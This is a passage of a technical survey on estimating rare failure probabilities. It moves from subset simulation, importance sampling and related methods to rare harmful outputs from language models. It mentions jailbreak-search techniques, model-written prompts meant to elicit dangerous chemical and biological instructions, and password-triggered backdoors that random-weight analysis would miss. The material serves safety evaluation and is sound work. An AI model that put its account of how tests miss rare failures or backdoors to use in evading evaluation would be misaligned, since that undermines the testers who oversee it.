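Splitting keeps the samples above each level and moves them in small steps. In the two-peak example, the table shows the share of points above each level that lie on the failure peak.

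| Share of the square above the level | Score at the level | Share of these points on the failure peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.55 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.775 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 0.794 | 42% |
| 0.0001% | 0.9 | 100% |

If each batch were an exact draw from above its level, the samples would gradually concentrate on the failure peak. But in 90% of runs the first batch of 1,000 contains no point from that peak, and small steps can't move a sample across the flat region between the peaks. All the samples then stay on the harmless peak, where the level rises slowly towards 0.8 and never reaches the threshold.

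Splitting can also lose a region that its first batch did reach. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed examples in which subset simulation moves towards the wrong failure region. One has two independent bell-curve inputs, u₁ and u₂, and fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5. Each input has a safety margin that falls to zero at failure, and the score is the smaller margin with its sign reversed:

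- The margin for u₁ is 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ after that.
- The margin for u₂ is 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ after that.

Large values of u₁ cause about 99% of the failures, since u₁ is about 110 times as likely to exceed 4 as u₂ is to exceed 5. But the margin for u₁ hardly changes until u₁ is close to 4, while the margin for u₂ falls steeply at first and then levels off. A search that keeps the samples with the smallest margins therefore moves towards large u₂. Breitung ran the search with 500 samples per level and found that they moved in this wrong direction.

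If each level keeps the best tenth of the samples, those with a small u₁ margin make up about half of the samples above the first level but only about 1% of those above the second. Their true share then rises to 7%, 51% and finally 99%. With 500 samples, the search keeps 50 at the second level, and if these were independent, there would be a 60% chance that none came from the main region. A run that loses this region will tend to estimate only the other region's probability, which is less than a hundredth of the correct answer.

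The score causes the problem. With margins of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂, the same failures would be easy to find because the search would favour u₁ from the start. Breitung describes a similar two-part system with such linear margins, and subset simulation works as expected on it. *Subset sampling method*, the documentation for the algorithm in the OpenTURNS software library, warns users that counterexamples to the method exist.

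A tester of an AI system can rarely rule out such a case, because the score's behaviour near undiscovered failures is unknown.

### Why a low estimate can look stable

In the earlier example, the input fails above 4 or below −4. Suppose the search has found only the failures above 4, and its proposal has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 samples, the importance-sampling estimate will be about half the true probability, with an apparent relative error of 2%. If the user repeats the calculation with new samples, the answers will agree to within a few per cent.

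The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, because the proposal can produce a sample below −4. It does so about 6 times in 10¹⁶ draws, and such a sample has a weight of at least 26 billion. If one of the 10,000 samples fell there, the estimated failure probability would be more than two million. The usual error estimate is calculated from the variation among the sampled weights, so it does not account for the region the samples missed.

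Repeating a search from the beginning is a better check, because different runs may find different regions. In Breitung's example, the estimates should form two groups, one near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and another near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Repeated runs are less informative when the main region is harder to find. If each run has a 60% chance of losing that region, at least one of ten runs will almost certainly find it. If the chance is 99%, all ten will miss it about 90% of the time, and their agreement will look like evidence that the estimate is right.

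Even when a search misses no failure region, the spread of its estimates across runs can be misleading. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a standard example with two equally likely failure points, and the estimates were skewed and far from a normal distribution. Their logarithms were much closer to normal. A confidence interval built from the mean and standard deviation of the raw estimates would therefore be unreliable, and one built from the logarithms would be better.

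### A separate box for each cluster

When one box has to span two peaks, an obvious repair is to use two boxes. This need arose in acoustics, where several people may talk at once. Do and Silverman (2008), in *A method for locating multiple sources*, grouped nearby high-scoring points into clusters and then ran SRC. They report that the method located the active talkers in recordings of five people in a noisy room, without needing the number of talkers as an input.

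In *SRP-PHAT methods of locating simultaneous multiple talkers*, Do and Silverman (2010) tried two other ways of forming the clusters. One fits a mixture of bell curves to the points. The other picks, one at a time, the highest-scoring points that are most likely to belong to different clusters. SRC then contracts separately within each cluster. Do and Silverman tested both methods on five simultaneous talkers in a room with loud noise and strong echoes.

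In the two-peak example, clustering would help the search sample the failure peak much more often once a point has hit it. Suppose the search draws a box 4 units wide around that point. If the peak lies entirely inside, it fills a sixteenth of the box, and about 60 of 1,000 new points will hit it. Before clustering, 1,000 points in the large box had only an 8% chance of hitting it at all.

The user must choose either the number of clusters or how far apart two points must be to belong to separate clusters. A distance that is too large merges neighbouring peaks. Khanal and Silverman (2015), in *Multi-stage rejection sampling (MSRS)*, note that earlier methods for locating talkers had trouble when the talkers stood close together. A distance that is too small splits one peak into many and divides the search budget among them.

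Clustering cannot find a region that contains no samples. It also has to happen before the search discards lower-scoring points, because that step would remove four out of five hits on the failure peak. Talkers are a fairly easy case because each produces a peak that a first round of a few thousand points can hit.

### Mixtures of proposals

The same idea for importance sampling is to use several bell curves as the proposal. Each curve k has a share π_k of the samples and a density q_k(x). To update the curves, the method works out how much of each sample belongs to each curve:

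r_k(x) = π_k q_k(x) / Σ_j π_j q_j(x)

It then fits each curve by weighted maximum likelihood as before, multiplying each sample's importance weight by r_k(x). Repeating the two steps lets different curves settle on different groups of samples. Moss (2021) proposed a mixture version of the cross-entropy search in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, partly because the original can get stuck at a local optimum.

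*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines a mixture of curves with rising score levels. The method assigns each sample to the curve under which it is most probable, then takes elites from every curve so that no single curve sets the level. It weights each sample by its original probability divided by its average density under all the curves, which prevents enormous weights when one curve moves into a region covered by another.

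They tested it on a problem with two inputs, three failure regions and a failure probability of 0.35%. The table shows the relative error over 100 runs, measured before a further step that reuses old samples.

| Samples per curve in each round | 2 curves | 4 curves | 6 curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| 100 | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| 150 | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| 200 | 21% | 4% | 3% |

More curves also mean more samples, but that does not explain the whole difference. With 300 samples a round, the error was 24% for two curves with 150 samples each and 10% for six curves with 50 each. The error with two curves hardly fell as the sample grew, as one would expect if two curves often fail to cover all three regions. An older method with a single curve had errors of 73% to 84%.

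Mixtures are hard to fit when there are many inputs. A bell curve in 200 dimensions has 20,100 separate variances and covariances. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) drew 10,000 samples a round and kept the best 20%. That left an average of 250 samples for each of their eight curves, which is far too few to estimate so many numbers reliably.

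Their remedy is a mixture of probabilistic principal component analysers. Each curve may stretch freely along only a few directions, eight in their tests, and has the same width in all the others. The covariance matrix becomes

C = W Wᵀ + σ²I

where W holds the eight directions and σ is the common width. In 200 dimensions, this takes about 1,600 numbers per curve instead of 20,100.

The tests included an artificial function with four equal failure regions, an oscillator that can swing too far either way, and an F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The F-16 could fail by hitting the ground or by stalling. The table shows the cross-entropy method's errors, averaged over 50 trials, and the restricted mixture's standard deviation between trials. The last column gives the calculated error of naive Monte Carlo with the same number of samples as the restricted mixture.

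| System | Inputs | Ordinary mixture | Restricted mixture | Naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions | 40 | −99.7% | −2.4% ± 1.8% | ± 19% |
| Four regions | 60 | −99.9% | +0.1% ± 2.7% | ± 19% |
| Oscillator | 100 | −99.9% | −1.2% ± 2.4% | ± 19% |
| Oscillator | 200 | −99.9% | +0.4% ± 3.1% | ± 19% |
| F-16 | 202 | −99.9% | −49% ± 62% | ± 15% |

With the ordinary mixtures, the estimates for the oscillator and the F-16 were consistent across trials but wrong. Every estimate was about a thousandth of the true value, and their standard deviation rounded to zero.

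Lost regions alone can't explain errors this large. A method that found only one of the four equal regions would give an estimate 75% too low, not 99.7%. The ordinary mixtures must also have been a very poor fit to the regions they did reach, probably because their curves were too narrow in some directions. The restricted mixture therefore seems to have helped at least as much by coping with high dimension as by covering separate regions.

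The F-16 test is more informative about lost regions. The ordinary mixtures produced only stalls, while the restricted ones produced both stalls and ground collisions. Yet the ordinary mixtures scored higher on coverage, a measure of how many real failures have a generated sample nearby. Kruse and colleagues had calculated coverage on the sensor errors fed into the simulation, and noticed the missing collisions only when they looked at the resulting flights. Although the restricted mixtures found both kinds of failure, naive Monte Carlo would have estimated the failure probability more accurately with the same number of runs.

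A mixture needs at least as many curves as there are failure regions, and the user has to choose that number beforehand or set it generously. The mixture can keep a region that its samples have reached but has no special way to find others. Helal and Elvira placed their first curves at random, which gives one of them some chance of reaching a new region, much as restarts do.

### Searching a simpler space

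Another repair reshapes the space so that the failure regions are easier to cover. A normalising flow is a neural network that reversibly maps a complicated distribution to a simple bell curve in a space called the latent space. Neural bridge sampling also uses such a mapping to help its samples move.

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, applied importance sampling to the latent space directly:

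1. Run many ordinary simulations and train a flow on their outcomes.
2. Choose a set of points to represent each failure region, either from recorded failures or by hand.
3. Map these points into the latent space and draw the smallest ellipsoid around each set.
4. Use the distance to the nearest ellipsoid as the score, and fit a proposal with the cross-entropy method or a similar one.
5. Map samples from the proposal back to ordinary outcomes.

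They compared this with the same procedure in the original space, on three simulators with two failure regions each. In the table, coverage is the share of real failures with a generated sample nearby, and all results are for the cross-entropy method.

| System | Failure probability | Error, original space | Error, latent space | Coverage, original space | Coverage, latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
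| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | −92% | +46% | 49% | 79% |
| Racing car in a corner | 0.62% | −96% | −4% | 58% | 81% |
| F-16 | 0.43% | −100% | −61% | 4% | 58% |

The latent space gave better coverage in all three tests, but it produced an accurate failure probability only for the racing car. The overestimate for the robot may come from the ellipsoids, which surround the failure points and so include some safe outcomes. Kruse and colleagues suggest that fitting ellipsoids inside the failure region could make the estimates less conservative.

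Training the flow also took enough simulations to estimate the failure probability directly. The F-16 flow used a million runs, which at the stated rate would include about 4,300 failures, and counting them would give the probability to within about 1.5%. The method makes more sense when the definition of failure changes later, because the same flow can be reused for the new definition.

This repair requires the most prior knowledge. The user must supply points for each failure region, so they must already know how many regions there are and roughly where they are. The repair cannot discover any others. If the training runs never entered some part of the space, the flow's probabilities there are also guesses.

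### Looking where no sample has been

To find an untouched region, a method has to place some samples away from its best results. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, mention an earlier technique that adds a bulge to the score around a region already found, so that the next search goes elsewhere. In the two-peak example, flattening the harmless peak would let every hit on the failure peak survive, instead of one in five. But the flattened area is only 10% of the square, so keeping 1,000 new points out of it would raise the chance that at least one hits the failure peak only from 9.5% to 10.5%.

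Liao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Event Detection by Acquisition-Guided Sampling*, try to find as many failure regions as possible on a small budget. They fit a Gaussian process to the results so far and use it to calculate how promising each untested point is. Bayesian optimisation, the standard method of this type, tests the most promising point next, and so tends to keep returning to the region where it expects the best value. Liao and colleagues instead draw points at random, with a probability proportional to

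e^(a(x) × T(x))

where a(x) is how promising the point is. T(x) is the square root of the product of its distances to all the points already tested, so it favours areas that the search has not visited.

One test used a function with two inputs and three separate target regions, which were tried at two sizes. After 80 evaluations, one version of the method had found an average of 1.87 regions when they were small and 2.50 when they were larger. Judging by the regions' areas, 80 uniformly random points would find about 0.8 and 2.2. The method therefore helps most when the regions are small, though even the small ones each filled about 0.4% of the space, 40 times the share of the failure peak in the two-peak example. On a function with 25 regions, the method also generally found more of them than Bayesian optimisation. On a real amplifier circuit with 14 design parameters, the two performed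 comparably.

The method does not need the number of regions or an example of a failure, but it assumes that the score is smooth enough to predict from nearby points. A peak that fits between the tested points has no effect on the Gaussian process, so the distance term only spreads the samples evenly until one happens to land on the peak.

Another approach, used by the algorithm MAP-Elites, divides the space into cells and keeps the best sample found in each. It makes new samples by slightly changing the kept ones, and compares each new sample only with the one already in its cell. In the two-peak example, a grid of 100 by 100 cells would prevent better-scoring samples on the harmless peak from replacing a hit on the failure peak. Drawing one random point in each of the 10,000 cells hits the failure peak with a probability of 68% to 92%, depending on how the peak lies across the cells. Drawing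 10,000 random points without the grid hits it with a probability of 63%.

A grid over every input is impossible when there are many, since ten inputs with 100 divisions each give 10²⁰ cells. Testers therefore build the grid from two or three features of the result, such as the speed and angle of a collision. They don't need to know how many failure regions there are, but they need to choose features that separate them. If two different failures have the same speed and angle, they fall in the same cell and the algorithm keeps only one. The algorithm can reach empty cells, provided that small changes to existing samples lead there or that some samples still come from the whole input space. Because it keeps one sample per cell regardless of how probable that sample was, the filled grid maps failures but doesn't estimate their probability.

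Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) try to combine this kind of protection with a probability estimate. They argue that sequential methods such as the cross-entropy method and subset simulation can be drawn away from important regions because they search for failures and fit their distributions at the same time. Their method, niching importance sampling, first fills the important failure regions with samples and only then fits a mixture proposal. To fill the regions, it borrows from evolutionary algorithms the practice of maintaining samples around several local optima at once.

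The method also has to correct the weight of each part of the mixture. When Markov chains cannot cross between two regions, the number of samples from each region is proportional to the number of chains that started there, which may be unrelated to the region's probability. If nine chains start in a region that holds 10% of the failure probability and one starts in a region that holds the other 90%, an uncorrected mixture would put 90% of its samples in the less probable region.

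Kinnear and DiazDelaO's method does not require a known failure or a known number of regions, and they report that it consistently avoided the breakdowns of existing methods on several functions with more than one peak. It assumes that the inputs follow normal distributions or can be converted to them. Keeping samples around several optima protects regions with low early scores, which would help in Breitung's example. But a sample must still land on a peak as narrow and isolated as the one in the two-peak example before the method can keep it, and none of the repairs here achieves that with far fewer samples than blind sampling. Kanjilal and Bect (May 2026) still described several dominant failure regions as a prominent challenge in estimating failure probabilities.

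## 2024 to 2026: rare inputs that make a language model fail

Most of the searches described so far vary numbers, such as speeds, sensor errors and pixels. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, varied text instead, and simplified the problem so that they could check the answer. They drew inputs at random from a known distribution, gave them to a model that always emits its most likely token, and estimated how often that token was a particular rare token, the target.

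The target token stands in for a harmful output, though it need not be harmful itself, and the model fails whenever it emits the target. A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and emits the token with the highest logit. The input is the only source of randomness, so the failure probability p is the probability of drawing an input for which the target has the highest logit.

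### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton used three small transformer language models with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. Each input has 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently. The text is mostly nonsense, but its probability is easy to calculate, as importance sampling requires.

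To get reference values, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens for each model and distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, though two of the models had fewer than 256 such tokens with hexadecimal inputs. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 times. With that budget, the most common of these targets has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in naive Monte Carlo samples, and the rarest has a chance of about one in 15,000.

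### Searching among the inputs

Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers that search for inputs on which the target wins. The simpler one makes helpful tokens more probable at each position. It uses the slope of the target's logit to estimate how much the logit would rise if token x stood at position i. With s_i(x) for the average of this estimate over many inputs, the proposal distribution is

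Q_i(x) ∝ P_i(x) × e^(s_i(x)/T)

where T is a temperature that sets how strongly the proposal favours helpful tokens. If T is 1 and one token raises the logit by 2 more than another, it becomes about 7.4 times as probable relative to the other. The slopes depend on the rest of the input, so the method draws 256 batches of 256 inputs and updates the slopes after each batch. Its final estimate is the average of the importance-sampling estimates from all the batches.

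This proposal still picks every token independently. Suppose the model outputs the target if two positions hold "A B" or "C D", but not "A D" or "C B". To cover both patterns, the proposal must allow A or C in the first position and B or D in the second, so half of its samples are "A D" or "C B", which are useless. A single bell curve has the same problem when it must cover two separate failure regions, because it also samples the gap between them.

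The other sampler scores the whole input by the target's logit, M(x), and uses the proposal

Q(x) ∝ P(x) × e^(M(x)/T)

It samples from this distribution with MCMC. At each step, the chain picks a random position, uses the slopes there to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Wu and Hilton adapted the method of suggesting tokens from an existing search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. This sampler can account for A going with B, but it changes only one token at a time, so to get from "A B" to "C D" it has to pass through "A D" or "C B", where the logit may be much lower.

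Both samplers estimate the probability as zero unless they find an input on which the model outputs the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code would take far too long, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

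### Recombining activations

Their third method, quadratic logit decomposition, therefore works with the model's last-layer activation, the list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits, instead of looking for a failing input. The model outputs the target token when that token's logit is higher than every other token's. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the activation, so the activations that produce the target form a single convex region. A search among activations therefore has only one failure region to find, even though many unrelated kinds of input may produce the target.

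The method runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and whitens the resulting activations, which means rotating and rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. It then finds the shortest step from the average activation into the region where the model outputs the target, and splits every activation into a component along that step, a, and the remainder, b. It combines each a with every b, as if the two were independent. This produces 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them for which the model outputs the target.

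The method doesn't have to test all 4.3 billion pairs. Because the failure region is convex, the values of a that make the target win with a given b form one interval. The method sorts the values of a once and counts how many fall in the interval for each b.

The method needs fewer samples when the two parts contribute more equally to the failure. Wu and Hilton calculate the number needed when both parts are normally distributed. For a failure probability of one in a billion, their formulas give about 32,000 samples if a and b matter equally and about 100,000 if b matters twice as much as a. If only a matters, recombining the parts does not reduce the number of samples, and the method needs a billion.

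The larger problem is that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Suppose a and b are each unusually large on one input in 1,000, but never on the same input. If the target occurs only when both are large, its true probability is zero, but the method would estimate one in a million. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of the importance samplers. More samples reduce random error but not the error from assuming independence.

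### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the recombination with multilevel splitting. Their method, published in July 2026, works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record the last-layer activations and whiten them.
2. Choose a prior, meaning a simple distribution that stands in for the unknown distribution of activations. Each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails.
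3. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations. Score each by its logit margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The failure threshold is zero.
4. Set a level that 40% of the activations pass, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
5. Move every activation with 900 small MCMC steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed each level, as in ordinary splitting.

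For a whitened activation u, each MCMC step proposes

u′ = u + h × (slope of ln π at u) + √(2h) × noise

where π is the prior and h sets the step size. The slope is that of the prior and not, as in neural bridge sampling, that of the score. It pulls activations back towards typical values, while the rising levels push them towards the target.

The heavy tails matter because rare targets lie far from the average activation. A coordinate of 6 or more has a probability of about one in a billion under a standard bell curve and one in 1,100 under this Student-t distribution. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning tests, configurations with a bell-curve prior typically had about five times the loss of matching configurations with the Student-t prior. Runs that took random steps without using the slope typically had about twice the loss of runs guided by it, even when the random runs took twice as many steps.

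A target with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels, so the method scores some 41 million activations. This is feasible because computing logits from an activation takes only the model's final step. Parulekar and Liu sample activations before the normalisation in that step. The normalisation bends the regions that score above the intermediate levels, so the argument that there is only one region to find holds only approximately for them.

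### How the methods compare

Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's test on the same models and distributions. The importance samplers often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided these zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more between targets.

In ten combinations of model and distribution, this scatter (the standard deviation of splitting's errors across targets) ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for the decomposition. Repeating a run on the same target typically changed splitting's estimate by at most about 0.1 powers of ten, so here too, agreement between runs does not show that an estimate is right.

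The prior seems to cause the worst errors. Parulekar and Liu varied its tails on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs. One estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with the standard setting, compared with six with somewhat thinner tails and 11 with a bell curve. The MCMC moves seemed to work properly in the runs they checked, including runs with severe underestimates, so more moves would probably not have helped.

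Wu and Hilton had ranked the methods differently, with both importance samplers ahead of the decomposition. Their code for the decomposition contained an error that made the method look worse, which may partly explain the difference. Parulekar and Liu corrected the error and also treated zero estimates differently.

### How to score an estimate of zero

Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate p̂ by the Itakura–Saito loss:

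p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so being wrong by a factor of ten gives the same loss at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. But an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by replacing every estimate x with a·x^c + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c for each method and distribution to minimise the loss. An estimate of zero then became b, a sensible guess. Choosing b requires the true probabilities of other targets, which someone testing a real system would not have.

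Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the shifted-power Bregman loss, scores the raw estimates. In its basic form it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to p̂

The integral adds up a penalty for every step between the truth and the estimate. The penalty is larger for steps close to zero, and the small constant ε keeps it finite. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to the truth. The setting α controls how much more the loss penalises an underestimate than an overestimate. It penalises both equally at α = 1.5, and it becomes the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2 if ε is zero. The table shows the losses with ε set to zero.

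| Estimate wrong by a factor of | Either direction, α = 1.5 | Too high, α = 2 | Too low, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

With Parulekar and Liu's values of ε, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion target gives a loss of about 30 at α = 1.5 and 3,000 at α = 2. For a one-in-100,000 target, the loss is about 3,400 at α = 1.5 and 30 million at α = 2. The next table gives the average losses over the eight distributions.

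| Layers | α | Independent-token sampler | MCMC sampler | Decomposition | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting does best at α = 1.5, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model, and the decomposition does best at α = 2. The ranking reverses because at α = 2 an estimate 1,000 times too low adds as much loss as 168 estimates 1,000 times too high. The decomposition mostly overestimates, while splitting errs in both directions and a few very low estimates dominate its average loss. This doesn't mean the decomposition is more accurate, since multiplying all of splitting's estimates by a suitable constant could also reduce its loss at α = 2. Overestimating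 may still be preferable in a safety audit, where a missed risk is worse than a false alarm.

Splitting and the decomposition nearly tie on the two-layer model because of one distribution, the hexadecimal inputs. Without it, the average losses at α = 1.5 would be about 19 for splitting and 52 for the decomposition.

The rarest targets also have uncertain reference values. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat the decomposition on every model at α = 1.5. Splitting's advantage was concentrated among the rarer targets, and on the two- and four-layer models the decomposition did better for targets more common than about one in two million.

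Splitting is also slow, taking 300 to 400 times as long per target as the decomposition and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers. By Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one estimate on the two-layer model takes about as much computation as eight million ordinary runs of the model. Naive Monte Carlo can use the same runs for all 256 targets, but splitting must start again for each one, so splitting for all of them takes as much computation as about two billion ordinary runs. That is nearly half the number used for the reference values. The comparison should be more favourable on large models, where a full run takes far more computation than the final step, but Parulekar and Liu tested only small ones.

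### Activations that no text produces

The sampler can reach activations that no real text produces. There are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Splitting and the decomposition can both place samples between those points and count them as failures. If no input triggers a target, its true probability is zero, but both methods could still return a positive estimate.

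Fitting the prior to recorded activations keeps the samples near real ones, but the match is loose. Whitened activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, while the Student-t distribution's is about 1.29. The prior also has a single peak. If two unrelated kinds of input trigger the target, the real activations may form two clusters inside the failure region, and the prior merges them into one. Working with activations makes the failure region easier to find but makes its probability harder to know.

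To fix the failure, a developer also needs an example of it. The importance samplers produce inputs that anyone can rerun, whereas splitting produces lists of 512 numbers. Parulekar and Liu recommend checking splitting's estimates against real inputs.

So far, all of these methods have estimated the probability of a single token after random, meaningless text. Harmful behaviour usually spans many tokens, so Dorman and colleagues study full completions.

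### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A developer may care more about whether any prompt will cause a failure after release than about one exact probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of such a failure from a small set of prompts. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a random response shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never produced a harmful response can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, so prompts that all look safe can be ranked by risk.

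They then extrapolate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

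Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Reducing the share of prompts tenfold has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold reduction does the same. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of about −1.8, or a probability of 1.7%.

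Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote the prompts to draw out instructions about the substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate it from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling.

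Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across forecasts that used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

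They also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 responses to each prompt and checking them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

This method assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test, which is unlikely if attackers adapt to the model. It can also miss a rare kind of failure that is unlike the others. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 makes the model fail through a trick that no other prompt uses. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, while 100,000 prompts after release have an 86% chance. If the test set doesn't include one, the line through its ten worst prompts contains no information about the trick. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most three orders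 of magnitude, so forecasts for billions of prompts remain untested.

### Estimating without samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected output of a simple kind of neural network without running any inputs through it. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

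If the input to a single ReLU follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 21,000 samples to estimate this average with a typical error of 1%. Wu and colleagues extend this kind of exact calculation to whole networks. They start from the exact distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, tracking the means, the covariances and, if needed, higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. They calculate the effect of each matrix multiplication exactly and approximate the effect of the activation function. The approximation becomes more accurate as the layers get wider.

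In their rare-event test, the network had four hidden layers of width 256, and an output above 3 counted as a failure. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. For failure probabilities around two in a million, its relative error was below 30%, while naive Monte Carlo with that many samples would have a relative error of about 1,000%. The method still beat all the alternatives they tested at probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

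The method involves no search that could miss a region, but its approximation assumes random weights. Wu and colleagues prove their accuracy results only for untrained networks with normally distributed inputs. Depth is also a problem, since with eight hidden layers their most detailed version did worse than naive sampling at the widths they tested.

Training creates a harder problem, because it gives the weights structure. If a network has learned to misbehave only when its input contains a certain password, a calculation that treats its weights as random would likely miss that response. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as partly structured and partly random. They expect that finding the structure will require access to the network's training history or, if an adversary chose the weights, to the process that selected them.

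## 2024 to 2026: rare outputs from a fixed prompt

A language model that picks its tokens at random can answer a prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Wu and Hilton removed this randomness by always taking the most likely token. Several newer methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate the probability p that the model's random choices lead to a failing answer.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch adds one token, and each complete path is one answer. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. But a search can stop partway along a path and sample any number of continuations from the model. Each continuation is an exact draw from the model's distribution over answers with that opening, so the search can copy promising partial answers without the MCMC moves that subset simulation needs.

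### The value of a partial answer

The value v of a partial answer is the probability that it ends in failure if the model continues it. Before the first token, v equals p. For a complete answer, v is 1 if the answer fails and 0 if it doesn't. In between, v is the average of its possible values one token later, weighted by the model's token probabilities.

Suppose 99% of answers open with a refusal and 1% open with "Sure". If those that open with a refusal end in failure once in a million times and those that open with "Sure" once in 1,000, the overall probability of failure, p, is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. About 91% of failures then open with "Sure".

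An ideal search would pick each token with probability

P(token) × v(after the token) / v(before the token)

In the example, it would open with "Sure" 91% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole answer cancels all the values except the first and last, which leaves P(x) f(x)/p, the ideal proposal (P restricted to the failures). Nobody knows the values, though, and estimating even one of them is another rare-failure problem.

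### Learning the values

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a model to approximate these values. They call the approximation a twist function, ψ. The search then works on a whole population of partial answers:

1. Extend each partial answer by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution Q.
2. Give it the weight P(token) ψ(after) / [Q(token) ψ(before)].
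3. Draw a new population from the old one, with probability proportional to weight, so that promising partial answers multiply and others disappear.
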